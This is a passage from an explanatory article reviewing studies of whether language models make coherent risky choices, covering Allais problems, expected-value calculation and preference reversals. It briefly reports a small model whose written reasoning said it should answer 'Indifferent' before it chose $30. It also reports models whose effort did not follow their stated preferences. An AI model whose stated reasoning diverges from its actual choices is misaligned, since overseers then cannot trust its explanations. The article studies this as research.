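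The usual remedy for position bias, as in the baseline, is to run both option orders equally often, so that position favours each option in half the sessions. But averaging can hide how strong the bias is. The variant's share of 0.61 in Problem 1 could come from 0.61 in both orders, or from 0.95 with the safer option first and 0.27 with it second. A model that always picks the first option has a share of exactly one half in both problems, and therefore a shift of zero. Studies should therefore report the two orders separately as well as their average.

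The same study reports that models violate the "independence of irrelevant alternatives", which is easily confused with the independence axiom. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that adding a third, clearly worse option to the menu not change the odds of choosing the first option over the second. The independence axiom concerns mixing the same lottery into both options, which leaves two options on the menu. On Buchanan and Foster's index, 1 means the odds did not change and 0.5 means they tripled or fell to a third. The twelve models they tested scored between 0.12 and 0.92. The study's portfolios included no common-consequence problems, so these scores are not evidence of an Allais pattern.

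### Scoring sensitivity to expected utility

Another way to score a model is to estimate how closely its choices follow expected utility overall. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) does this with a formula in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(α × expected utility). The number α measures the model's sensitivity to expected utility. When α is zero, the model chooses at random, and as α grows, the model approaches always choosing the best option. If utility runs from 0 to 1 and one of two options has an expected utility 0.1 higher, a model with an α of 20 chooses it 88% of the time.

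Unlike a verdict of "consistent" or "inconsistent", a graded score can distinguish a model that makes occasional mistakes on close calls from one that ignores the stakes, and it can combine answers from many different problems. Helzner applied such a score to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models chose which insurance claims to investigate and chose among gambles modelled on Ellsberg's urns, with about 300 choices at each of five temperatures. The analysis supported an effect of temperature in two of the four combinations of model and task. GPT-4o, for example, became less sensitive on the insurance task as the temperature rose. Claude showed no clear effect on the same task, but the experiment could have reliably detected only an effect at least about twelve times as large as the estimate.

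The score depends on the assumed formula, the problems used, and the starting assumptions about plausible values of α. Helzner therefore uses it to compare conditions within a design and warns against reading it as an absolute measure of rationality.

The formula has a more specific weakness on common-consequence Allais problems, where it can't distinguish a perfectly systematic violation from random answers. Suppose a model always chooses 1A and 2B. The difference in expected utility is the same in both problems, so the formula predicts the same share of A choices for both. Its best fit to shares of 100% and 0% is 50% each time, which gives an α of zero. A model that answered by tossing a coin would get the same score.

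Adding a second number to the formula can fix this. The number raises or lowers the log-odds of the safer option in Problem 1 only. For a single item, it equals the difference in log-odds from the worked example, 0.94 for the variant and 0.42 for the original. When fitted to many items together, the extended formula can separate a model's overall sensitivity to expected utility from its pull towards certainty, provided the noise is about equally strong in both problems.

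## How models choose in risky problems they have not seen

No published study appears to have given a current language model both Allais's original problems and disguised versions of them, so the evidence on how models handle unfamiliar versions is indirect. One study used new lotteries with Allais's structure, but the models predicted other people's choices. Other studies recorded the models' own choices in new risky problems, but those problems either lacked Allais's structure or came with an instruction that determined the answer.

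These studies are still useful because they help distinguish recall from the main alternative explanation, expected-value calculation, which works just as well on a problem the model has never seen.

### Famous problems beside edited ones

Imperatrice and colleagues came closest in design, giving the decision model Jev famous problems and edited versions side by side. None of their tasks is an Allais problem, but the nearest tests zero-risk bias, people's tendency to prefer removing one risk completely even when another option would prevent more harm. Complete safety has some of the same appeal as the sure million in 1A.

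In the original problem, Jev ranked three options, one of which removed a risk entirely but prevented less harm than the other two. It ranked that option last in 488 of 500 answers. In the edited version, it chose between two equally costly options and took the one that prevented more harm in 413 of 500 answers. Of the other 87 answers, 86 came when the better option was listed first. Jev took the better option 65.6% of the time in that order and 99.6% of the time in the reverse order, so these answers seem to reflect option order rather than a bias that the famous wording had hidden. Ranking three options is also a different task from choosing between two. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether Jev recognized the original problem, and it has no bearing on the independence axiom.

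Editing a problem did not always matter. Jev also answered nine trick questions whose obvious answer is wrong. The researchers had adapted three of them, and Jev got each of the nine right in all 500 attempts.

### Allais-type lotteries, but other people's choices

The problems closest to Allais's are those of Ellis and Huang. Each of their two sets of 13 lottery pairs includes six Allais-type questions in two groups of three, and one of these groups uses Allais's own probabilities. In its basic form, that group looks like this, with M as the smaller prize and H as the larger:

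1. M for sure, or H with probability 10/11
2. M for sure, or H with probability 10%, M with probability 89% and nothing with probability 1%
3. M with probability 11%, or H with probability 10%

Comparing questions 2 and 3 tests for the common-consequence effect, and comparing questions 1 and 3 tests for the common-ratio effect, so the two tests need three questions instead of four. Ellis and Huang's version gives the safe option a 95% chance. Anyone who copies it needs to adjust the other options to match, because lowering that chance alone changes what the problems have in common.

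The models predicted people's choices rather than making their own. After 267 people had each made 13 choices and described their preferences in writing, Claude Opus 4.5 predicted their next 13 choices from either the earlier choices or the description. It was right 74% of the time using the choices and 71% using the description. On the Allais-type questions alone, the figures were 70% and 66%. GPT-5.4 gave similar results.

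The closest evidence of Claude's own choices comes from a baseline agent that received no information about the person. It matched people's choices 65% of the time, but the match rate does not show which options it chose. Examining its answers to the Allais-type questions would show whether Claude produces the Allais pattern on new lotteries when it has no one's choices to copy.

Claude's predictions from people's choices agreed 80% of the time with those of a simple expected utility model that Ellis and Huang fitted to each person. Both methods predicted the same person from the same 13 choices, so they would often agree even if Claude itself didn't reason by expected utility. People who showed more Allais-type effects were also harder to predict, with each additional effect lowering Claude's accuracy by 2.6 percentage points when it had their choices and by 4.1 points when it had their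 descriptions. These findings concern how well a model can represent someone else, not whether it recognizes a problem or whether its own choices obey the independence axiom.

### An independence test that asks for arithmetic

Tak and colleagues tested models' own answers against the independence axiom. They asked a model to choose between two lotteries, mixed each with the same third lottery, and asked again. They counted a reversal as a violation and scored each model by the share of cases in which its choice stayed the same. The models included small open-weight ones from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families, with and without written thinking.

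Their sample question offers these options:

- A: 67% chance of $30, 33% chance of $10
- B: 67% chance of $20, 33% chance of $10

Before the options, the prompt includes the instruction "Your goal should be to maximize your monetary gain." The model then only has to find the option that pays more on average, here $23.40 against $16.70, without deciding how much risk to accept. Anyone who does this correctly satisfies the independence axiom, because expected value is a special case of expected utility in which each additional dollar adds the same utility.

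The sample question can be answered without the multiplication. Both options have the same chance of paying $10, and otherwise A pays $30 where B pays $20, so picking B is a mistake whatever the model's attitude to risk. Many models find such questions easy. In their own tests, Buchanan and Foster found that models uniformly respected stochastic dominance, the principle of not choosing an option that is worse at every level of payoff.

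The same instruction would make Allais's problems unsuitable for testing the axiom. A model told to maximise its monetary gain should answer 1B and 2B. If it answered 1A and 2B, it would have failed to follow the instruction in the first problem, and its answers would not show whether it would violate the axiom when free to choose.

Tak and colleagues added the instruction because they needed to know in advance which lottery the model should prefer. But a test of independence does not require this. The researcher can first let the model choose between $50 for sure and a 5/6 chance of $60. Problem 1 of the tied variant gives that choice a 24% chance of counting and otherwise pays $50 under both options. Problem 2 is the same, except that it otherwise pays nothing. The axiom requires the same preference in all three choices, whichever lottery the model prefers.

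Leaving out the instruction can also cause problems. In a test of another axiom, Tak and colleagues simply asked Qwen3-8B whether it preferred $20 or $30. In its reasoning, the model wrote that an AI has no personal preferences, that the question might be testing this, and that it should answer "Indifferent". It then answered $30. Small models may therefore treat a question about preferences as a question about what they are supposed to say, and their written reasoning may not match their choice.

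On the independence test, the higher scores with thinking on mostly show that thinking helps a model follow an instruction and calculate correctly. The test is nominally about the independence axiom, but it could not have detected an Allais-type preference.

### Stories and symbols

*An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) used new scenarios to keep memorised answers out of the test. Five models (GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without thinking) made choices in seven scenarios, one of them a French translation of another. Each scenario had three options with the same expected value: half a point for sure, an even chance of one point, or a 25% chance of two points. A point might represent market share, territory or a lead in a game. Each scenario had one version about gains and one about losses, so the experiment tested framing rather than the independence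 axiom.

The effect of framing varied enormously between stories. These are the shares of answers that took the sure option in the English scenarios, with all five models combined:

| Scenario | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 88.8% | 8.0% |
| Border dispute | 67.5% | 25.2% |
| Maritime crisis | 54.6% | 24.2% |
| Business merger | 62.4% | 65.6% |
| Trade route | 82.1% | 88.0% |
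| Career change | 41.6% | 87.2% |

The models took more risks when facing losses, as people usually do, in the championship game and the two military disputes, but they did the opposite in the career scenario. Payne argues that they therefore cannot have been applying a memorised rule to "gamble more when losing", since such a rule should apply to careers as much as to sport. This is a reasonable argument against one rule applied everywhere, but a model could still recognise the textbook set-up in some stories and miss it in others.

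The stories also changed more than how the options were described. In the gains version of the championship game, the score is tied with two minutes left, and the sure option guarantees a small lead. If any lead wins the title, the sure option is the best choice. In the losses version, the team is 15 points behind, and the sure option only stops the opponent from adding another half point, which does nothing to help the team win. GPT-4o gave roughly this reason for gambling. An expected utility maximiser who cares about winning could therefore also play safe in the tied game and gamble when behind.

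Payne then removed the stories and gave GPT-4o and o3 only symbols: a starting point, three actions with their probabilities and payoffs, and a value function V(Δ) = Δ, which counts every change at face value. The models had to find the action with the highest expected value. In 396 of 400 answers, they said the three actions were equally good, and framing made no difference.

Payne concludes that the models' biases are linked to language. That may be right, but the symbolic prompt removed the language and also instructed the models to be risk-neutral, so calling the options equal was the correct answer. A better control would describe the three lotteries in plain words, with no story and no value function.

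Removing the story did not fully hide the source either. In one answer, o3 called V the "prospect-theory" value function, possibly because the prompt was titled "Reference point problem", a phrase closely associated with that theory. Models might also recognize an Allais item written in symbols, since textbooks often present the independence axiom that way.

### Lotteries with the risk taken out

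*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2026), an update of the 2023 "Homo silicus" paper, gives a more careful argument against memorisation. One of its experiments builds on work by the economist Ryan Oprea, who asked people to value sets of 100 boxes, some containing $25 and the rest empty. In the lottery version, a person received the contents of one random box. In the mirror version, the person received the average amount across all 100 boxes, so there was no risk.

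People usually value lotteries in a fourfold pattern. They overvalue small chances of a gain and undervalue large ones. They are too afraid of small chances of a loss and too hopeful when the chance is large. Oprea found the same pattern in the mirror version, where the right answer is the average payoff. He took this as a sign that the pattern arises because people struggle with complicated problems, not specifically because of risk. Critics replied that the participants had probably mistaken the mirror version for a lottery.

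Horton and colleagues gave the lottery and mirror versions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a DeepSeek model, with 19 probabilities from 5% to 95% and larger prizes than Oprea's. They also told some of the models that they were very bad at maths, average at it, or a mathematical genius. This produced 15,200 answers. The two weaker models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, deviated markedly from expected value. The three stronger models mostly gave the expected value, but showed the fourfold pattern most clearly when told that they were very bad at maths. In every model, the answers to the two versions varied together.

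Horton and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that the models were repeating memorised answers. First, Oprea's study became widely known only in 2024, and the new experiment changed its probabilities and prizes, so the models are unlikely to have recalled the exact questions. Second, random noise would not produce the same pattern in five models. Third, if the models had been repeating the usual result for lotteries, stated mathematical ability should have made no difference, because Horton and colleagues found no well-established link in the literature between poor maths and the fourfold pattern. They think it more plausible that the models learned how people handle complicated choices from the human writing in their training data.

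The last part is the weakest. A model told to be very bad at maths may take this as an instruction to make typical human mistakes, and people's mistakes with lotteries are well known. It could then produce the fourfold pattern without having read that poor maths causes it. The experiment is good evidence that the model did not recall specific questions, but the model could still have applied a general lesson about lotteries to any problem with probabilities.

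This experiment cannot test the independence axiom because it used a single prize. With one prize, an expected utility maximiser can produce any pattern of valuations that rises with the probability. If someone values a 10% chance of $50 at $8, we can set the utility of $8 at a tenth of the utility of $50, and do the same at every other probability. The resulting utility function may look odd, but it fits the valuations. Valuations can contradict the axiom only if the problems have more outcomes, as Allais's do.

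The mirror idea would work well in an Allais test, though. In Problem 1 of the tied variant, option B would be 20 boxes with $60, 76 with $50 and 4 empty ones. It would pay the average of all the boxes, which is exactly $50, the same as option A. In Problem 2, both options would pay exactly $12. Since neither problem would involve any risk, a model that still preferred A in Problem 1 and B in Problem 2 would be responding to how the problems look rather than expressing an attitude to risk.

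### A famous game and its shortened version

The St. Petersburg game is an older puzzle than Allais's. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, doubling with each further toss. Each possible toss adds $1 to the expected value (½ × $2 = $1, ¼ × $4 = $1, and so on), and there is no limit to the number of tosses, so the expected value is infinite. Yet people will pay only a small amount to play.

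In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models for the most they would pay. The newest models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, dated from April 2026. Most models had written thinking turned off, and the prompt asked for only a number. At a temperature of 0.7, 26 models gave a finite amount, with a median of $10. At a temperature of zero, 25 did, with a median of $20. These amounts look like the answers cautious people give.

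The researchers then limited the game to 20 tosses, which gives it an expected value of $21. At the higher temperature, 26 of the 28 models bid according to the expected value, and 25 did so at temperature zero. The full game pays at least as much as the shortened one for every sequence of tosses, so anyone who prefers more money should value it at least as highly, however cautious they are. But if the median finite bid was $10 for the full game and all but two models followed the expected value of $21 for the shortened one, at least 11 models must have bid more for the shortened game than for the full one.

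In the full game, calculation gives infinity, which is useless as a bid, so a model has to get its number some other way. In the shortened game, calculation gives $21, which is a usable bid. This difference is a simpler explanation for the models' answers than the idea that they recognised the famous game, gave the famous human answer, and calculated only when the game changed, though recognition may have played a part.

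Another of the study's variations supports the simpler explanation. When the researchers kept the full game but told the model that it had $100 or $10,000 in total, 13 of the 28 models bid nearly everything they had. The added sentence limited the bid but left the game as recognisable as before. Likewise, when models had $10,000 and could play 100 times, about half bid the full $100 per game. Asking the models to imagine being human helped somewhat, but 73 of 112 response patterns stayed in the same category.

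The study is less clear evidence about recognition than it seems, and it does not test independence. A cleaner test of recognition would keep the infinite game but disguise it, for example as a machine that doubles its output until it breaks down. If the models still bid $10 or $20, their caution would not depend on knowing the game's name. Allais's problems avoid this difficulty because their expected values are finite, whether or not the problems are disguised.

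### Do models just compute expected values?

If models mainly calculate, disguising Allais-type problems should affect their answers much less than masking the probability puzzles did.

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) provide the broadest support for the view that models calculate expected value, in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*. They tested 20 models and 360 people on three pairs of lotteries that resemble classic problems without copying them. They varied the order of the options, described outcomes as gains or losses, and asked for no explanation, a short one or a mathematical one. They then compared each model's pattern of choices with that of an imaginary agent who always chooses the lottery with the higher expected value.

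The models fell into two groups. The leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had correlations with the imaginary agent between 0.86 and 1, and order and framing hardly affected them. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had correlations below 0.5, and order and framing affected them strongly. People's correlation with the agent was only 0.14, partly because the researchers had chosen lotteries on which people depart from it. The conversational models were not very similar to people either. Among the leading models, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest correlation with the human answers, at 0.42, and people were much less sensitive to order and framing than the conversational models.

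Training in mathematical reasoning seems to explain much of the difference. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved like a conversational model, while a version trained for mathematics behaved like a reasoning model. Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B showed a similar split. This fits the idea that reasoning models treat a choice between lotteries as a maths problem.

Ge and colleagues also replaced the stated probabilities with lists of 20 or 100 past outcomes, which makes calculation harder. The leading models all then chose less like the expected value agent, with a modest shift for the reasoning models and a large one for the conversational models. Such lists could also disguise Allais's problems, but a random list might leave out the rare outcome of winning nothing. A random list of 20 outcomes from 1B would contain no zero about 82% of the time (0.99^20 ≈ 0.82), and would then show an option that had never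 paid less than $1 million. An Allais test with past outcomes should therefore use a list of 100 that contains exactly one zero.

Three pairs of lotteries are too few to show that a model is exactly risk-neutral, because a slightly cautious agent, a risk-seeking one and one that only calculates expected value can all make the same choices. The researchers also fitted a formula to each model's choices, in which an exponent of 1 means risk neutrality, a lower exponent means caution and a higher one means risk-seeking. The exponent was 0.87 for GPT-5.1 and 1.33 for Olmo-3-7B-Think, yet the formula predicted both models' choices almost perfectly. The study provides evidence about calculation and stability, but it does not report a common-consequence comparison.

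The gamble data in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* allow a finer check, because they separate choices by which option had the higher expected value. Nine models chose between a sure amount and an even-chance gamble over gains and losses of up to £12. Eight of them took the gamble this often:

| Model | Gamble had the higher expected value | Gamble had the lower expected value |
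|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5 | 94.3–99.9% | 0.2–10.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.5% | 10.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.0% | 21.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 31.9% | 22.8% |

The ninth model, GPT-4o mini, took the gamble more than half the time even when the gamble had the lower expected value. Expected-value calculation therefore describes the choices of five models well, those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 70B less well, and those of the other two hardly at all. Only GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 received a version about buying shares, and they still followed expected value in at least 99% of cases in most conditions.

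Other studies found signs of unprompted calculation. Tak and colleagues gave no goal in their later gambles, but thinking models still tended to choose as if each dollar counted the same. When Ellis and Huang had Claude describe people's preferences from their choices, it used the words "expected" and "value" about seven times as often as people did in their own descriptions. The lottery information listed expected value as the "average payment", so Claude seems to have supplied the technical term itself.

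Even when a model calculates expected values in its written reasoning, they may not decide its answer. By Payne's estimate, o3 calculated the expected values correctly in about 85% of the military scenarios, found that they were equal, and then decided on other grounds, such as deterrence or the danger of escalation. In one territorial dispute, it did the same arithmetic in two answers but negotiated in one and sent forces in the other.

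None of these gambles closely resembles 1B, either. Much of the evidence comes from gambles with even chances, and Tak and colleagues' gambles had winning probabilities between 30% and 70%. A model could follow expected value throughout that range and still reject 1B because of its 1% chance of winning nothing.

### What happens when expected values tie

When the options are worth the same on average, the models cannot choose between them by calculation, and they clearly favour the safer one. In the gamble data, eight of the nine models took the gamble in only 10.8% to 38.1% of these ties. In Payne's symbolic problems, GPT-4o and o3 picked the sure option in all 399 valid answers once the prompt no longer allowed them to declare the options equal. In one of those answers, o3 wrote, "A natural tie-breaker is to select the risk-free option."

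This habit would not affect answers to the original Allais problems, where the expected values are far apart, but in the tied variant a model's choice depends on exactly what the habit is.

The model might prefer whichever option varies less. In Problem 2, a 24% chance of $50 varies less than a 20% chance of $60 (the variances are 456 and 576), so the model would choose 1A and 2A, which is consistent with expected utility theory. Or the model might prefer a sure thing and have no rule for choosing between two gambles. It would then always choose 1A, but its choice in Problem 2 might depend on something arbitrary, such as the order of the options. If it chose 2A half the time, it would show an Allais shift of 50 percentage points even if it had memorized nothing about the Allais problems.

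The existing ties cannot distinguish these habits because almost all of them set a gamble against a sure amount. Tak and colleagues' version of Ellsberg's urns is the exception, since both options are gambles. Most models nearly always chose the urn with known odds, but that may be because the other urn's odds were missing, and Allais's problems leave out no such information. Testing models on a few dozen ties between two ordinary gambles would help to distinguish the habits. It would also show how large an Allais shift to expect from tie-breaking alone, before anyone attributes the shift to memory.

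## What the results can show about coherent preferences

A model tested on the original problems and on a good set of disguised variants may show an Allais shift on both sets, only on the originals, only on the variants, or on neither. Each of these four outcomes has more than one explanation.

| Shift on the original? | Shift on the variants? | Explanations that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The model repeats how people answer Allais's problems, or it has a human-like pull towards certainty that the variants don't trigger |
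| No | Yes | The model repeats the theory's lesson on the original, or the original's expected values are too far apart for a pull towards certainty to show, or the variants reveal a tie-breaking habit |
| Yes | Yes | The model has a stable pull towards certainty, or it applies a general lesson about how people treat sure things |
| No | No | The model has coherent preferences, or it calculates expected values, or it recognises the variants too, or its choices are too one-sided to shift measurably |

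If a model shows the Allais shift only on the original problems, that looks like memorisation, but people often show the same difference between the original and disguised versions. Distinguishing memorisation from a humanlike pattern of choices requires comparing the model's answers with people's answers to the same variants.

A current reasoning model is perhaps most likely to shift only on the variants, if their expected values are tied. It would calculate expected values on the original problems and take 1B and 2B, but it would have to choose on some other basis when the values tie. Raising the larger prize slightly, as described for the tied variant, shows whether the shift is only a tie-breaking habit.

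A shift on both the original and the disguised problems is the best evidence of a lasting disposition. The disposition may well come from human writing about risk, but it still helps predict the model's next choices. A shift that is only a reaction to the phrase "for sure" is more of a problem, and replacing the phrase with "100% chance" can test for this.

### Why finding no shift proves so little

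Suppose a model takes the riskier option nearly every time, in both problems of every item. It could have coherent preferences and little aversion to risk, but three other explanations fit the results equally well.

The model may be calculating expected values, which determines its choice only when one option has a higher expected value than the other. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, GPT-5 nano followed expected value almost perfectly under two ways of running the task, labelled "single" and "joint". But when the expected values were equal, it took 14% of gambles under "single" and 44% under "joint".

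The model may also have recognised the variants as Allais problems. In fresh sessions it can't adjust one answer to fit the other, but it can still recall that Savage settled on the A options, or apply the rule "pick the higher expected value".

The model's choices may also be too one-sided to shift, as in the worked scoring example. In the same gamble data, GPT-5.2 took the safer option only 0.8% of the time when the gamble had the higher expected value. With a share that low, even a substantial preference for certainty could go undetected. A zero shift is much more informative if the researcher first adjusts the larger prize until the model is nearly indifferent.

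### *Utility Engineering* and outcomes that no textbook covers

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) makes the boldest claim that language models have coherent preferences. The study had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a US government shutdown, or a 10% fall in global poverty. Each model saw the options in both orders and usually answered each prompt ten times.

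They then fitted a utility to every outcome, with a mean μ and a variance σ², so that the probability of choosing x over y came as close as possible to

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns a difference in utility into a probability. If these utilities also predict choices left out of the fitting, a single ranking explains the model's answers well. The predictions improved as models got larger. Cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, fell below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models.

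To test whether models followed expected utility theory, the researchers had them compare lotteries with other outcomes and fitted a utility to each lottery from those choices. Under the theory, the utility of "50% chance of $100, 50% chance of $0" should equal the average of the utilities of $100 and $0, weighted by their probabilities. The average gap between the fitted utility and this weighted average was smaller in more capable models.

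It also shrank for lotteries that stated no probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities of individual Democratic candidates winning, weighted by their chances. A model can't produce that result by multiplying stated payoffs by stated probabilities.

This design largely avoids contamination by Allais's problems. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, and there is no textbook answer to whether a kayak is better than a cloud storage account. A model can't pass the test by remembering two famous answers. It may have absorbed human opinions about many of the outcomes, but those opinions would still have to be consistent with each other for it to pass.

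The lottery test can miss violations of the independence axiom, though, because it averages errors over many lotteries, and a small error on one option is enough to produce the Allais pattern. Suppose a model assigns a utility of 0 to winning nothing, 0.8 to $1 million and 1 to $5 million. Then 1B is worth 0.10 × 1 + 0.89 × 0.8 = 0.812, slightly more than the 0.8 of 1A. If certainty adds 0.02 to the sure million, 1A rises to 0.82 and the model prefers it. Problem 2 has no sure option, so the model still prefers 2B, by 0.10 to 0.088. It therefore shows the Allais pattern with an error of only 2% of the utility range on a single option.

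### What critics and replications found

Some of the apparent preferences may come from forcing models to choose. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) re-examined the study's finding that models value lives differently by country, using a scale on which models rated their preferences. A ranking of countries appeared when the scale had no neutral point, but the scores were much more uniform when one was included.

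Mazeika and colleagues noticed that models with no clear preference often pick "A" (or "B") regardless of which option it labels, and they treat this as a way of expressing indifference in a forced choice. They average over both orders, which turns such answers into a 50–50 split and made the fitted utilities predict better. Averaging can't reveal indifference in a model that favors the same option in both orders. An Allais test could include a separate run with "equally good" as a third answer, which would be especially informative on tied variants.

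Critics also objected to the question's wording, which has the model compare the states of the world that two observations imply. News that doctors cured someone of malaria in a country without malaria is partly bad, because it suggests an outbreak. A model could rank it below the same news from elsewhere without valuing the patient's life any less. When one critic reworded the question, GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities became much weaker.

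In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) challenge the claim of coherence more directly. They took outcomes from the original study and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each. After checks, 100 "ladders" of seven statements remained. A model then compared every statement in each ladder with 30 unrelated statements. If the model prefers stronger versions to weaker ones, its chance of choosing the ladder statement over an unrelated one should never fall as the ladder statements get stronger.

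Models chose the stronger of two steps on the same ladder 97.3% of the time on average. But when the steps were compared with outside statements, only 59.5% of the seven-step curves rose without a dip. More capable models were not clearly more coherent. Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.0%, while GPT-5.4 with reasoning on scored 58.6%. Turning reasoning on raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 sizes by 17 to 33 points, but lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5% to 70.7%.

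The 59.5% understates coherence, because a curve fails if it dips even slightly at any point, and most curves did rise overall. The measure can also overstate coherence, because a completely flat curve passes. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1% with reasoning on, but its average curve was notably flat, and only 58% of its curves showed a statistically reliable trend. As in the Allais test, some of its choices may have been so one-sided that making an option stronger or weaker hardly changed them, which would explain some of its apparent coherence.

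Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) also support the original finding in *AI Revealed Preferences*. They made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, so that each choice had a consequence, and found that more capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles. This may be compatible with Ajayi and colleagues' results, since a model can rank very different tasks consistently and still be inconsistent across seven versions of one statement. The Allais test is closer to the second case because it depends on small differences between similar options. Neither study used lotteries, so neither tested the independence axiom.

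*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) also found consistent rankings in seven newer models. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. Zhou and Ackerman then told the models that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

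The models could have done better work, because the work they produced after a direct appeal to make an effort won 76.8% of comparisons. The stakes also had some effect. When success would fund something harmful, the models' work won only 40.5% of comparisons against work with no outcome attached. A consistent ranking can therefore predict further choices very well without predicting how hard a model will work for what it ranks highly.

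### Testing axioms on generated problems

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes a more systematic approach based on representation theorems, which prove that behaviour satisfies certain axioms if and only if some objective can explain it. A researcher generates a large set of choice problems, collects the model's answers and computes how far they are from satisfying the axioms. No human has to supply correct answers, and using new problems reduces the risk of contamination.

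If a model gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 50% chance, and will bet at those odds, it will pay $1.10 for two bets that together return exactly $1. The guaranteed loss of 10 cents can serve as a score for how incoherent its probabilities are. Andrews describes similar scores for spending a budget at different prices and for dividing money between uncertain states of the world.

Applied to Allais-type problems, the approach can catch inconsistencies that separate tests miss. In the tied variant with prizes of $50 and $60, p = 0.24 and q = 0.20, a model that chooses A in both problems shows no Allais shift. If the utility of winning nothing is set at zero, these choices imply that $50 has more than 5/6 the utility of $60. If the same model chooses B in both problems when p is raised to 0.25, it again shows no shift, but its choices now imply that $50 has less than 4/5 the utility of $60.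 No utility function fits all four choices, even though the model passes each Allais test separately.

The proposal's limits apply equally to the Allais test. A pass shows only that the answers collected satisfy the axioms, and the answer to the next problem may introduce a violation. Andrews gives the example of GPT-3.5, which scored above 0.997 out of 1 on tests of consistent spending. Those tests involved only two goods and relatively few budgets, and richer problems would give a model more chances to give inconsistent answers.

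Coherence also does not make a model's goals good. Mazeika and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. If GPT-4o really has that preference, making the preference more consistent would not make it better.

Andrews adds that the choice of axioms matters, because full expected utility rules out attitudes that may be reasonable, such as caution about unknown probabilities. The proposal also counts different answers to two descriptions of the same problem as a violation, which an Allais test with only one wording per item cannot detect.

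### Choosing one gamble and pricing another higher

Even a model whose choices are all consistent with one another may give prices that contradict them. An 80% chance of $300 and a 20% chance of $1,200 both have an expected value of $240. Many people choose the first but would demand more money to sell the second. Psychologists call this a preference reversal, and O'Donoghue and colleagues trace its discovery to Lichtenstein and Slovic in 1971.

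In a 2026 experiment, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5 gave 25,920 separate answers to questions about such gambles. For each of 28 pairs, they chose between the gambles in one session and set a selling price for each gamble in two others. Eight more pairs, in which one gamble was simply better, served as a check. The researcher asked each question ten times for every combination of three prompt formats and each model's lowest and highest reasoning settings.

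If c is the share of answers choosing the safer gamble and v is the share of price comparisons in which the safer gamble gets the higher price (splitting ties evenly), the inconsistency rate is

c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v.

In the main format, the models' choices and prices disagreed in an average of 48.4% of comparisons at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest. Most of these disagreements went in the same direction as in people: the models chose the safer gamble but priced the riskier one higher. This happened in 38.9% of comparisons at the lowest settings and 25.4% at the highest, while the opposite happened in 9.5% and 5.3%.

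Randomness alone can inflate this rate, as it can with pairs of Allais answers from separate sessions. A model that answers every question by tossing a coin scores 50%. The gap between c and v is a better measure. It gives the smallest amount of disagreement possible under any pairing of the answers. The gap averaged 34.2% at the lowest settings and 27.1% at the highest, so noise does not explain most of the result. The models rarely contradicted themselves when one gamble was simply better.

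A model that passes an Allais test can still have preferences that a trader could exploit, because the test compares the model's choices only with each other. A model could pass by taking the safer option in both problems of every item, yet price the safer gamble at $200 and the riskier one at $260. If it would also buy at those prices, a trader could sell it the riskier gamble for $255, take that gamble back in exchange for the safer one, and then buy the safer one back for $205. The trader would have both gambles again and a profit of $50.

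The experiment does not show why the models reversed their preferences. Choosing between gambles may draw attention to the probabilities, while pricing them draws attention to the payoffs, which is a common explanation for the same reversals in people. The models may also have learned the pattern from the large literature on preference reversals, so these gambles need disguised versions as much as the Allais problems do.

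Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found a similar mismatch in ordinary purchases. Six models read a description of what someone wanted, then estimated the most that person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotel rooms. If a model puts the limit at $300 for one flight and $250 for another, it should also judge the two equally attractive when the first costs $50 more. The answers often disagreed, and no single set of dollar values could reproduce them. These were judgments about somebody else's preferences, but here too a model's answer depended on which of two equivalent questions it got.

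One can also ask a model directly about its priorities. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) compares the relative severity a model reports for different errors, such as a missed case and a false alarm, with the relative severity its decisions imply. Consistent choices between lotteries don't guarantee that these two match either.

### A violation is not necessarily incoherent

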